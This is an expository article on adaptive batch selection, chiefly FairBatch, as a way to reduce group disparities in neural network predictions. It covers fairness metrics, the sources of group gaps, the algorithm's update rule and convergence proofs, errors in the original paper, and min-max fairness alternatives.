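# Adaptive batch selection for reducing group disparity in neural networks, and its limits

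## How training batches are drawn and how group gaps are measured

Adaptive batch selection is a training method that aims to narrow differences in how well a neural network predicts for different groups of people. Neural networks learn from small sets of examples, called batches, and the training program adjusts the network slightly after each one. Batches are ordinarily drawn at random. In adaptive batch selection, the program instead measures how well the network currently does on each group and changes the group make-up of the next batches, usually by including more examples from the group with the worse results. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as gender, race or age, is called the sensitive attribute. The group disparity, or gap, is the difference between groups in a stated measure of the predictions.

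Such gaps occur in systems already in use. UK police forces compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that after a review by the National Physical Laboratory, the Home Office admitted the software was biased. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the laboratory's false match rates for one of the looser settings: 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. A gap like this can have several causes, and choosing training examples differently helps with only some of them.

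### Loss, gradient, batch, epoch

A network's predictions depend on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, written $w$. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label: the worse the prediction, the higher the loss. Writing $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$, the average over all $n$ training examples is

$$R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w).$$

The formula for this average has no term for groups. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, call the average the empirical risk, so ordinary training is also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

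To lower the average, the program computes its gradient, a list of slopes that shows how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. Doing this over the full dataset at every step is wasteful. Bottou and colleagues imagine a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one: the full gradient costs ten times as much to compute and contains nothing new. So the program uses a batch $S$ of $b$ examples instead, and updates

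$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\alpha}{b}\sum_{i \in S}\nabla \ell_i(w),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Batches typically hold 32 to 512 examples, according to *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee* (2026). In practice, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes, the program shuffles the data, cuts them into consecutive blocks and takes one step per block. One pass through all the blocks is an epoch, after which it shuffles again.

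Why can a batch stand in for the whole dataset? If every example has the same chance $b/n$ of entering the batch, and an example that enters counts for $1/b$ of the batch average, then on average it contributes $(b/n)\times(1/b) = 1/n$. That is exactly its share in the full gradient. A single batch will be off, but the errors have no systematic direction, and statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives this derivation for batches drawn without replacement. Shuffling adds something stronger: because an epoch's batches split the data between them, their errors at any fixed weights sum to zero, a property that *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) uses in its proofs. (The weights do move during an epoch, so this is tidier on paper than in a real run.)

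All of this assumes that every example is equally likely to be drawn. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *FairBatch*, a method for choosing batches, that unequal probabilities change the objective the network learns to minimise. If example $i$ is drawn with probability $p_i$, the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(w)$.

### How an average leaves a group behind

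A training set of 1,000 people might include 100 women and 300 men with a positive label, such as "will repay the loan", and 600 people with a negative label. A batch of 200 drawn in proportion contains, on average, 20 positive women, 60 positive men and 120 negatives. Partway through training, the model misclassifies 30% of the positive women and 10% of the positive men.

That is 30 missed women and 30 missed men, so the two groups add equally to the average error even though a positive woman is three times as likely to be missed. Further training will not necessarily correct this. Positive women make up a tenth of the data and positive men three tenths, so a ten-point change in the miss rate changes the average error by one point for women and three points for men. A change to the weights that raised the women's miss rate by ten points and cut the men's by four would still lower the average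 error, because it would add 1.0 point and remove 1.2. Real training minimises a smooth loss instead of a count of errors, but each group's share of the data still determines its weight in the average.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a much more lopsided dataset. They trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and split the data into four groups by gender and hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a proportional batch of 200 would contain fewer than two. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy on new images was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

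### Measuring the gap

Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $A$ for the sensitive attribute, with 1 meaning positive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out three of the usual definitions. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive predictions:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

Equal opportunity asks for this only among people whose true label is positive:

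$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1).$$

Equalised odds requires this within each true label, so the same equation must also hold for $Y=0$. In each case, the gap is the difference between the two sides of the equation. Equalised odds has two such differences, and Roh and colleagues use the larger.

Other measures look at accuracy, the share of correct predictions. The accuracy gap between two groups is

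$$\left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=1)\right|,$$

and worst-group accuracy is $\min_a \Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a)$. The second goes with a different aim. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, list it as max-min fairness; the name min-max fairness describes the same goal in terms of error, which is to make the worst-off group's error as low as possible, whether or not the groups end up equal.

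These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same predictions. Suppose the 600 negatives in the running example are 400 women and 200 men, and the model classifies all of them correctly.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | |
| True label positive | 100 | 300 | |
| Positives the model finds | 70 | 270 | |
| Negatives the model marks positive | 0 | 0 | |
| Rate of positive predictions (demographic parity) | 14% | 54% | 40 points |
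| Share of positives found (equal opportunity) | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% | 0 points |

The model is 94% accurate for both women and men, but it has a 20-point gap in equal opportunity and so fails equalised odds as well. Its worst-group accuracy is 94% if the groups are women and men, but 70% if the groups combine gender with the true label, as in the hair-colour study. A worst-group figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined the groups.

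The 40-point gap in demographic parity would remain even if the model made none of its 60 errors, because it would then mark 20% of women and 60% of men as positive. Those percentages are the base rates, the share of each group whose true label is positive. When base rates differ, a perfect predictor cannot satisfy demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object to the measure for this reason. They also note that it would accept a model that picks qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match.

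Under equalised odds, both groups have the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $f$. A group with base rate $p_a$ then receives positive predictions at the rate $t\,p_a + f(1-p_a)$, and the difference between the groups is $(t-f)(p_0-p_1)$. Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or $t=f$. If $t=f$, the predictions are unrelated to the truth. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with an invented bank, where a third of experienced applicants repay and a tenth of young ones do. A model that approves 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds but is useless to the bank.

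Bargh and colleagues acknowledge that one practical advantage of demographic parity is that it needs no true labels, which are often missing or unreliable. Still, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a study that reports only one measure can hide the trade-off its readers most need to see.

### Where gaps come from, and what a change of sampling can reach

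Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proved that the expected error of group $a$ splits into three parts,

$$\bar\gamma_a = \bar N_a + \bar B_a + \bar V_a,$$

and that the gap between two groups is the absolute value of the summed differences in these parts. Noise, $\bar N_a$, is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. Bias, $\bar B_a$, is used here in the statistical sense: how far the typical trained model falls short of that best predictor. Variance, $\bar V_a$, reflects how much the model depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. A change of sampling can alter the bias and the variance. It cannot touch the noise.

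Of the causes of group gaps, sampling most directly addresses a shortage of examples, though only partly. If one model must compromise between groups, drawing women more often shifts the compromise towards them. But drawing the same 100 women twice as often adds no new women, and a flexible network can still fit details peculiar to those 100. To address this, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, recommend collecting more data from the group, or using a model that is less flexible or more strongly regularised (discouraged during training from fitting every detail). Increasing one group's share does not always worsen results for the other. In a study of Alzheimer's diagnosis from brain scans, some of the same researchers raised the proportion of women while keeping the dataset the same size, and results improved slightly for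 both women and men.

Batch selection mostly cannot close a gap that exists because the task is harder for one group. Petersen and colleagues discuss a chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Batch selection could not have raised the share of women any further. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue obscures part of the image. Others dispute this, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes later experiments that point to peculiarities of the datasets, possibly label errors or differences in recording quality. If the difficulty is noise, Chen and colleagues show that no model can close the gap without new information or extra error somewhere. Critics call it levelling down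 when predictions are made worse for the better-served group. A task can also be harder because the pattern is more complicated, even without extra noise. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that equal numbers are not enough in that case either, though extra draws may help because some of the error is reducible.

Sampling changes the base rates the model is trained on, which can reduce one kind of error and increase another. Suppose gender is the only useful information in some applicants' files. In the table, one woman in five is positive and three men in five are, so the model minimizes its average error on these files by predicting "negative" for every woman and "positive" for every man. All the positives it misses are then women. Drawing each positive woman four times as often as each negative woman makes the two equally common in the batches, so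 predicting "negative" no longer gives a lower average error for women, but false positives among women increase.

It can also make a model look fairer than it is. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), Sariola and colleagues used data from an audit study of age discrimination in hiring, a kind of study designed to isolate the effect of the sensitive attribute. After they resampled the data to equalise base rates, the classifiers seemed fair by the usual measures. But when they corrected the biased labels in the test data, they found that a 10% disparity remained, and that in some conditions the direction of the measured discrimination reversed.

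Biased labels are the worst case for sampling, because extra draws repeat the mistakes. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe an experiment on eleven combinations of medical image dataset and sensitive attribute. The experimenters relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on clean data. Where a network could not easily tell the groups apart from the image, accuracy did not fall significantly, mostly because the network applied the rule it had learned from the other group to the mislabelled group as well. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, as with sex in chest X-rays, the mislabelled group tended to lose accuracy. The experiment could detect this loss because its test labels were clean. Petersen and colleagues point out that when the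 test set contains the same systematic errors as the training set, nobody can detect the damage from the test results. A program that chooses its batches according to the measured gap would then be relying on an incorrect measurement.

### Where batch selection sits among the remedies

Developers can try to reduce group gaps before, during or after training. Before training, they can alter the data, for example by fixed resampling, which draws groups in constant proportions. During training, they can use reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight, or a fairness constraint, which adds a limit on the gap to the optimisation. After training, they can adjust the network's outputs, as Hardt and colleagues do by setting a separate decision threshold for each group. Adaptive batch selection works during training, but it changes only which data the program draws, not the network,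 the loss function or the update rule. Roh and colleagues need to change just one line of code, the one that picks the batch.

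## FairBatch: using the measured gap to set the next batch

FairBatch, which Roh and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021, replaces the line of code that calls the sampler, the part of a training program that decides which examples enter each batch. An ordinary sampler follows one rule throughout training, but FairBatch adjusts its rule after each epoch to give the group with the higher loss a larger share of the next batches.

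### Two nested problems

Roh and colleagues treat this as bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another. If $p_i$ is the probability of drawing example $i$, the two problems are

$$\min_{p}\ \text{Cost}(w_p), \qquad w_p = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(w).$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on whatever mix of examples the sampler supplies, which produces the network $w_p$. The outer problem is to find the mix whose trained network has the lowest cost, where the cost is some measure of the gap.

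FairBatch adjusts the batch mix while it trains the network. It begins with uniform draws, trains for an epoch, changes the mix a little and continues training the same network. Training a new network to completion for every candidate mix and measuring its gap would be very slow.

FairBatch samples uniformly within each group, so it has only one number to adjust for equal opportunity and two for equalised odds or demographic parity. Giving each person a separate sampling probability would mean choosing 1,000 probabilities for a dataset of 1,000 people.

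### Equal opportunity: one number to adjust

Let $L_{y,a}$ be the average loss over training examples with true label $y$ and sensitive attribute $a$, where $a=0$ for women and $a=1$ for men. Let $m$ be the number of training examples and $m_{y,a}$ the number with label $y$ and attribute $a$. A star means "all", so $m_{1,\star}$ is the number of examples with a positive label.

To fill each place in a batch, the sampler picks a cell and then an example from that cell at random. It picks positive women with probability $\lambda$, positive men with probability $\frac{m_{1,\star}}{m}-\lambda$, and people with a negative label with probability $\frac{m_{0,\star}}{m}$. The total share of positives therefore stays as it is in the data, and $\lambda$ only divides it between women and men. The two nested problems become

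$$\min_{\lambda\in[0,\,m_{1,\star}/m]} \left|L_{1,0}(w_\lambda)-L_{1,1}(w_\lambda)\right|,$$

$$w_\lambda=\arg\min_w\ \lambda L_{1,0}(w)+\left(\tfrac{m_{1,\star}}{m}-\lambda\right)L_{1,1}(w)+\tfrac{m_{0,\star}}{m}L_{0,\star}(w).$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then $L_{1,0}$ and $L_{1,1}$ are the miss rates for women and men, and the outer problem minimises exactly the gap in equal opportunity. In the running example, with 100 positive women, 300 positive men and 600 negatives, $\lambda$ can range from 0 to 0.40. At $\lambda=0.10$ the inner problem is ordinary training.

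### One update, step by step

After each epoch, or after some other fixed number of batches, the program does the following:

1. It runs the current network over the training data and computes the mean loss for each cell.
2. It finds the largest gap between cells that the fairness measure requires to be equal. Equal opportunity has only one such gap.
3. It moves the sampling parameter for that gap by a fixed step $\alpha$ towards the cell with the higher loss.
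4. It draws the next batches with the new shares.

For equal opportunity, the third step is

$$\lambda^{(t+1)}=\lambda^{(t)}-\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\!\left(L_{1,1}-L_{1,0}\right).$$

The model in the running example misses 30% of positive women and 10% of positive men. With these miss rates as the losses, $L_{1,1}-L_{1,0}$ is $-0.20$. Its sign is $-1$, so a step of 0.01 raises $\lambda$ from 0.10 to 0.11, and the share of positive men falls from 0.30 to 0.29. A batch of 200 now contains 22 positive women, 58 positive men and 120 negatives.

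Even two more women per batch can matter, because the mix of men and women determines how a change to the weights affects the average error. Ordinary training would have made a change that raised the women's miss rate by ten points and cut the men's by four. The last column of the table shows how this change affects the average error, in percentage points, as the mix shifts.

| $\lambda$ | Positive women | Positive men | Negatives | Effect on average error |
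|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 60 | 120 | −0.20 |
| 0.11 | 22 | 58 | 120 | −0.06 |
| 0.12 | 24 | 56 | 120 | +0.08 |

After two updates in the women's favour, the change no longer lowers the average, and training has no reason to make it.

In the paper, the sentence after the update formula gets the direction backwards, saying that $\lambda$ rises when its own group has the lower loss. The formula is right. It agrees with the pseudocode by Roh and colleagues, which adds $\alpha$ when positive women have the higher mean loss, and with their stated aim of drawing the disadvantaged group more often. A program that followed the sentence would cut the positive women's share to 0.09 and, as long as they remained worse off, keep cutting it until the batches contained none.

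The French research institute Inria has also published an implementation, and its update direction matches the formula too. The code starts from the groups' shares in the data and keeps $\lambda$ within its range. It builds each batch from a fixed number of examples per cell, and when a cell runs out, it goes through that cell again. In the running example, an epoch has five batches, so after the first update the program makes 110 draws from the 100 positive women and leaves ten of the 300 positive men unused in that epoch. At the upper limit, $\lambda=0.40$, it would draw every positive woman four times per epoch and no positive men.

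The user chooses the step size. Roh and colleagues try values between 0.0001 and 0.05 and use cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the training data and checking on the rest) to find one that combines high accuracy with a small gap. In a batch of 200, a step of 0.05 swaps ten people at once, Inria's default of 0.005 swaps one, and a step of 0.0001 corresponds to a fiftieth of a person. Inria's code rounds each cell's count to a whole number, so with the smallest step, adding one more positive woman to the batch would take about 25 updates.

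Users can also make the method less strict by changing $\lambda$ only when the gap exceeds a threshold, rather than whenever there is a gap. Roh and colleagues tried this and could trade accuracy against the size of the gap by varying the threshold. Measuring the gap and resampling made a FairBatch batch take 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one in their logistic regression runs.

### Mean loss in place of the miss rate

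The worked update used miss rates as the losses. In practice, the program compares each group's mean training loss. This loss is usually a smooth function that also depends on how confident each prediction was. Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, call it a surrogate for the unfairness measure. (Lee is also an author of FairBatch.) Their condition for demographic parity is exact when the loss counts errors, but FairBatch also uses it for other losses.

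The surrogate can point the wrong way. Take the common cross-entropy loss, which for a positive example is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network assigned to the positive label. Suppose the network gives $q=0.9$ to every positive person it finds. It gives $q=0.4$ to the 30% of positive women it misses, which are near misses, and $q=0.01$ to the 10% of positive men it misses, which are confident mistakes. The mean losses are then

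$$\text{women: } 0.7(0.105)+0.3(0.916)\approx 0.35, \qquad \text{men: } 0.9(0.105)+0.1(4.605)\approx 0.56.$$

The network misses women three times as often as men, but men have the higher mean loss, so FairBatch would give men a larger share of the next batch. Equal mean losses do not guarantee equal miss rates, so a user who cares about the miss rate should track it directly. The numbers in this example are invented, and in many datasets the two measures will rise and fall together.

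### When the steps lead to the best mix

Roh and colleagues prove that the simple rule works when there is one parameter and the losses are well behaved. In their result, $f$ is the loss that $\lambda$ multiplies, $g$ is the loss that $c-\lambda$ multiplies, and $h$ is the rest of the training objective. In the running example, $f=L_{1,0}$, $g=L_{1,1}$, $c=0.40$ and $h=0.6\,L_{0,\star}$. The gap at mix $\lambda$ is $F(\lambda)=|f(w_\lambda)-g(w_\lambda)|$.

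Lemma 1 states that $F$ is quasi-convex, meaning that for any two mixes $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$F(t\lambda+(1-t)\lambda')\le\max\{F(\lambda),F(\lambda')\}.$$

Such a function can fall and then rise, but it cannot rise and then fall again. A program moving downhill therefore cannot get trapped in a second valley. The lemma also states that, wherever the gap is not zero, the slope of $F$ has the same sign as $g-f$, which is why the update needs to know only which group has the higher loss. It requires one of two conditions:

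- $h=0$, so that the training objective contains nothing except the two groups' losses; or
- $f$, $g$ and $h$ are twice differentiable, and the matrix $H_\lambda=\lambda\nabla^2 f+(c-\lambda)\nabla^2 g+\nabla^2 h$ is positive definite at $w_\lambda$ for every $\lambda$ in the range.

$H_\lambda$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. If it is positive definite, the objective curves upwards in every direction around the trained weights. The running example would have to meet this condition because it includes negatives, so $h$ is not zero.

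The proof rests on an intuitive fact: raising a group's weight in training cannot make that group's loss worse relative to the other's. Take two mixes with $\lambda'>\lambda$ and let $w'$ and $w$ be the networks that minimise the training objective for each. Since $w'$ is best for its own mix and $w$ for its own,

$$\lambda' f(w')+(c-\lambda')g(w')\le\lambda' f(w)+(c-\lambda')g(w),$$

$$\lambda f(w)+(c-\lambda)g(w)\le\lambda f(w')+(c-\lambda)g(w').$$

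Adding the two lines and dividing by $\lambda'-\lambda$ gives $f(w')-g(w')\le f(w)-g(w)$. So $f-g$ never increases as $\lambda$ grows, and its absolute value falls until the two losses meet and rises afterwards. The same argument works with $h$ included, because adding the lines cancels it. The argument requires $w$ and $w'$ to be true minimisers.

Under the second condition, Roh and colleagues can also calculate how fast the difference shrinks:

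$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}(f-g)=-(\nabla f-\nabla g)^\top H_\lambda^{-1}(\nabla f-\nabla g).$$

The inverse of a positive definite matrix is also positive definite, so the right-hand side is negative whenever the two groups' gradients differ.

Quasi-convexity is weaker than convexity. Roh and colleagues give an example in which both losses are strongly convex functions of a single weight, $f=(e^w+e^{-w})/5$ and $g=(w-1)^2$, yet $F$ is not convex. A method that relied on the steepness of $F$ could have trouble with such a curve, but FairBatch uses only the direction of its slope.

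Proposition 1 then bounds the distance from the best mix $\lambda^\star$ after $t$ updates:

$$|\lambda^{(t)}-\lambda^\star|\le\max\{|\lambda^{(0)}-\lambda^\star|-t\alpha,\ \alpha\}.$$

Each update moves $\lambda$ closer to the best mix $\lambda^\star$ by $\alpha$ until it is within one step, and $\lambda$ stays within that distance afterwards. If $\lambda^\star$ were 0.175 in the running example, $\lambda$ would reach 0.17 in seven updates with a step of 0.01, then alternate between 0.17 and 0.18. With a step of 0.05, it would reach 0.20 in two updates but then alternate between 0.15 and 0.20, or between 30 and 40 positive women per batch. With a step of 0.0001, it would take 750 updates to reach $\lambda^\star$.

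The most important difference between this result and the training of a real network is that both statements are about $w_\lambda$, the network trained to the minimum for the current mix, whereas FairBatch updates the mix after a single epoch. Zeng and colleagues' convergence theorem for their variant, which covers two groups, makes this assumption explicit by letting the amount of training between updates go to infinity before the number of updates does.

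Networks with hidden layers also have non-convex losses, so training may stop at weights that don't minimize the loss. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for this case and point to their experiments instead. Most of those experiments used logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and a convex loss. The theory therefore fits the models they mostly tested better than the deep networks people might want to train with the method.

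Even where the proof applies, the best mix may not be fair. If positive women had the higher loss at every mix, perhaps because they were harder to classify, $F$ would fall all the way to $\lambda=0.40$. FairBatch would then correctly settle on a training set with no positive men, and some gap would remain.

### Equalised odds and the missing Hessian

Equalised odds requires equal error rates among negatives as well as among positives, so FairBatch uses two parameters. It draws negative women with probability $\lambda_1$, negative men with probability $\frac{m_{0,\star}}{m}-\lambda_1$, positive women with probability $\lambda_2$, and positive men with probability $\frac{m_{1,\star}}{m}-\lambda_2$. The outer problem is to minimise the larger of the two gaps,

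$$\min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2}\ \max\left\{|L_{0,0}(w_\lambda)-L_{0,1}(w_\lambda)|,\ |L_{1,0}(w_\lambda)-L_{1,1}(w_\lambda)|\right\},$$

where $\lambda_1$ runs from 0 to $m_{0,\star}/m$, $\lambda_2$ runs from 0 to $m_{1,\star}/m$, and

$$w_\lambda=\arg\min_w\ \lambda_1L_{0,0}+\left(\tfrac{m_{0,\star}}{m}-\lambda_1\right)L_{0,1}+\lambda_2L_{1,0}+\left(\tfrac{m_{1,\star}}{m}-\lambda_2\right)L_{1,1}.$$

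The paper makes another slip where it describes the draw in words. The last of the four probabilities uses $m_{0,\star}/m$, the share of negatives, but it should use the share of positives, as the paper's objective and Inria's code do. In the running example, the misprint would give positive men a probability of $0.60-0.10=0.50$, and the four probabilities would add up to 1.2.

With two parameters, finding the best direction is harder, because changing either one alters the network and so can alter both gaps. Suppose gap $i^\star$ is currently the largest. Roh and colleagues derive the slope of that gap with respect to any parameter $\lambda_i$:

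$$\gamma_i=\text{sign}(g_{i^\star}-f_{i^\star})\,(\nabla f_{i^\star}-\nabla g_{i^\star})^\top H_\lambda^{-1}(\nabla f_i-\nabla g_i).$$

Computing this exactly would require the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. FairBatch avoids the Hessian by setting every $\gamma_i$ to zero except $\gamma_{i^\star}$. In the remaining term, the same vector appears on both sides of $H_\lambda^{-1}$, so the product is positive and the slope has the same sign as $g_{i^\star}-f_{i^\star}$. The result is the one-parameter rule applied to the largest gap, with the other parameter unchanged.

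Roh and colleagues give two arguments for the shortcut, though neither proves that the other terms can safely be ignored. First, the parameter $\lambda_{i^\star}$ directly weights the two losses whose difference is largest, while the other parameter affects them only through the shared network. Second, if the gradient differences for the various gaps are roughly equal in size, the product is largest when $i=i^\star$, because a vector is perfectly aligned with itself.

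In the running example, the model classifies all the negatives correctly, so the gap among negatives is zero and the 20-point gap among positives is the largest. The program raises $\lambda_2$ from 0.10 to 0.11 and leaves $\lambda_1$ at 0.40. The next batch contains 80 negative women, 40 negative men, 22 positive women and 58 positive men. If the extra positive women made the network mark too many negative women as positive, the gap among negatives would grow, and once it became the largest, the program would start raising $\lambda_1$. The method can correct such side effects, but only one at a time and after they have appeared. The convergence guarantee doesn't cover this case, though Roh and colleagues found that the method still worked in their tests.

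### Demographic parity and the size of the groups

FairBatch measures losses, but demographic parity is about how often the model predicts "positive", whether or not it is right. To connect the two, count errors again, so that $L_{0,a}$ is the false positive rate and $L_{1,a}$ the miss rate. Group $a$'s rate of positive predictions is

$$\frac{m_{0,a}}{m_{\star,a}}L_{0,a}+\frac{m_{1,a}}{m_{\star,a}}(1-L_{1,a}).$$

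If all four cells are the same size, both fractions equal one half and the rate becomes $\frac12+\frac12(L_{0,a}-L_{1,a})$. Making $L_{0,a}$ equal to $L_{1,a}$ within each gender then brings both rates to exactly 50%. That is the basis for the version in the main text of the paper,

$$\min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2}\ \max\left\{|L_{0,0}(w_\lambda)-L_{1,0}(w_\lambda)|,\ |L_{0,1}(w_\lambda)-L_{1,1}(w_\lambda)|\right\},$$

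$$w_\lambda=\arg\min_w\ \lambda_1L_{0,0}+\left(\tfrac{m_{\star,0}}{m}-\lambda_1\right)L_{1,0}+\lambda_2L_{0,1}+\left(\tfrac{m_{\star,1}}{m}-\lambda_2\right)L_{1,1}.$$

Here $\lambda_1$ divides the women's places in the batch between women with negative labels and women with positive labels, and $\lambda_2$ does the same for men. Each gender's total share of the batch stays fixed.

The equal-size condition, $m_{0,0}=m_{0,1}=m_{1,0}=m_{1,1}$, is essential. The cells in the running example hold 400 negative women, 200 negative men, 100 positive women and 300 positive men. A model that misclassified 10% of each cell would satisfy both equalities but mark 26% of women and 58% of men as positive.

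For unequal cells, the appendix to the paper scales each loss by the cell's share of its gender, $L'_{y,a}=\frac{m_{y,a}}{m_{\star,a}}L_{y,a}$, and replaces the outer problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\in[0,1]^2}\ \max\left\{|L'_{1,0}(w_\lambda)-L'_{1,1}(w_\lambda)|,\ |L'_{0,0}(w_\lambda)-L'_{0,1}(w_\lambda)-c|\right\},$$

where $c$ is the share of women who have a negative label minus the share of men who do. In the inner problem, the scaled losses $L'_{0,0}$, $L'_{1,0}$, $L'_{0,1}$ and $L'_{1,1}$ have weights $\lambda_1$, $1-\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $1-\lambda_2$.

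In the running example, $L'_{1,0}$ and $L'_{1,1}$ are both already 0.06, because the model misses 30 of 500 women and 30 of 500 men. The model makes no false positive errors and $c$ is $0.8-0.4=0.4$, so the whole 40-point gap is in the other term. The model could bring that term to zero by wrongly marking 200 of the 400 negative women as positive, which would give women and men the same positive prediction rate of 54%. Other solutions exist, but they all involve errors because the base rates differ.

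The pseudocode uses a shortcut to make the same comparison. It computes every person's loss as if their true label were positive, so a loss that counts errors will count negative predictions. Negative women who receive a negative prediction make up 80% of all women, while negative men who receive one make up 40% of all men. The program then lowers the negative women's share of the draws. Starting from the shares in the data, a step of 0.01 lowers that share from 0.40 to 0.39, so a batch of 200 has 78 negative women, 22 positive women, 40 negative men and 60 positive men. The number of positive women rises from 20 to 22, as it does under equal opportunity, but here the two additional women replace two negative women instead of two positive men.

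Both versions in the paper rest on conditions that are sufficient for demographic parity but not necessary, so they can rule out mixes that would have satisfied it. Zeng and colleagues give a condition that is both, for groups of any size. For two groups it is $F_1=0$, where

$$F_1=\left[L'_{1,0}-L'_{0,0}+\frac{m_{0,0}}{m_{\star,0}}\right]-\left[L'_{1,1}-L'_{0,1}+\frac{m_{0,1}}{m_{\star,1}}\right].$$

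When the loss counts errors, each bracket is one gender's rate of negative predictions. In the running example, $F_1=0.86-0.46=0.40$, which is exactly the gap. Their update also changes both parameters at once. With a step of 0.01, it lowers the weight on negative women by about 0.007 and raises the weight on negative men by the same amount. This pushes the women's rate of positive predictions up and the men's down, whereas the first FairBatch update changes only the women's part of the batch.

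Despite these drawbacks, Roh and colleagues think matching prediction rates across groups can be useful when a model predicts reoffending from records biased against a minority.

### More than two groups

Zeng and colleagues describe the original algorithm as limited to two groups, but Roh and colleagues outline an extension to more. For equal opportunity with $n$ groups, comparing every pair would give $n(n-1)/2$ gaps. Their implementation compares only consecutively numbered groups (0 with 1, 1 with 2, and so on), which gives $n-1$ gaps.

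If every neighbouring pair is within a tolerance $\epsilon$, the first and last of $n$ groups can still differ by as much as $(n-1)\epsilon$. For example, five age groups with miss rates of 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% have no neighbouring gap above two points, but the youngest and oldest differ by eight. With a threshold of two points, the program would make no further changes. If the groups were numbered so that the 10% and 18% groups were neighbours, the program would measure the eight-point gap and act on it. Roh and colleagues consider comparing only neighbours a reasonable approximation when $\epsilon$ is small. With five groups, computing all ten gaps would add little computation, since the program has already measured the five losses.

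FairBatch can also handle labels with more than two values. In one test, Roh and colleagues sorted photographs of faces into four age bands, with race as the sensitive attribute and equalised odds as the fairness measure. Each age band had its own sampling parameters, and after each epoch the program adjusted only those for the band with the largest gap between races.

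## Sampling from the group that is doing worst

FairBatch chooses its batches based on the difference between groups' losses. Samplers that aim for min-max fairness use the highest group loss instead. Both approaches usually draw more examples from the group with the higher loss, but they behave differently when one group's task is harder for reasons that training cannot remove.

### Equal losses or the lowest worst loss

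A deliberately crude model shows the difference. It predicts the same number, $w$, for everyone, and its loss is the squared error. Men's true values average 0 with a variance of 0.5, and women's average 1 with a variance of 2. The average losses are then

$$L_{\text{men}}(w)=w^2+0.5,\qquad L_{\text{women}}(w)=(w-1)^2+2.$$

The variances are noise that the model cannot reduce, because it has no other information about anyone. If women make up a share $q$ of the batches, training settles at $w=q$.

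| $w$ | Women's loss | Men's loss | Gap | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0 | 2.06 |

A method that minimises the gap selects $w=1.25$, where both groups do worse than at $w=1$. A min-max method stops at $w=1$, because a larger $w$ raises the women's loss. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that, in general, a model with equal group losses never gives any group a lower loss than the min-max model does. This is because when all losses are equal, each is the worst loss, and the min-max model has the lowest worst loss available.

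A penalty on the gap could reach $w=1.25$, but sampling alone could not, because women's share of a batch cannot exceed 1. In this example, a sampler designed to reduce the gap and one designed to reduce the worst group's loss would both end up drawing only women. Martinez and colleagues note that with two groups these two aims always agree if the models considered are all Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other model does better for one group without doing worse for another.

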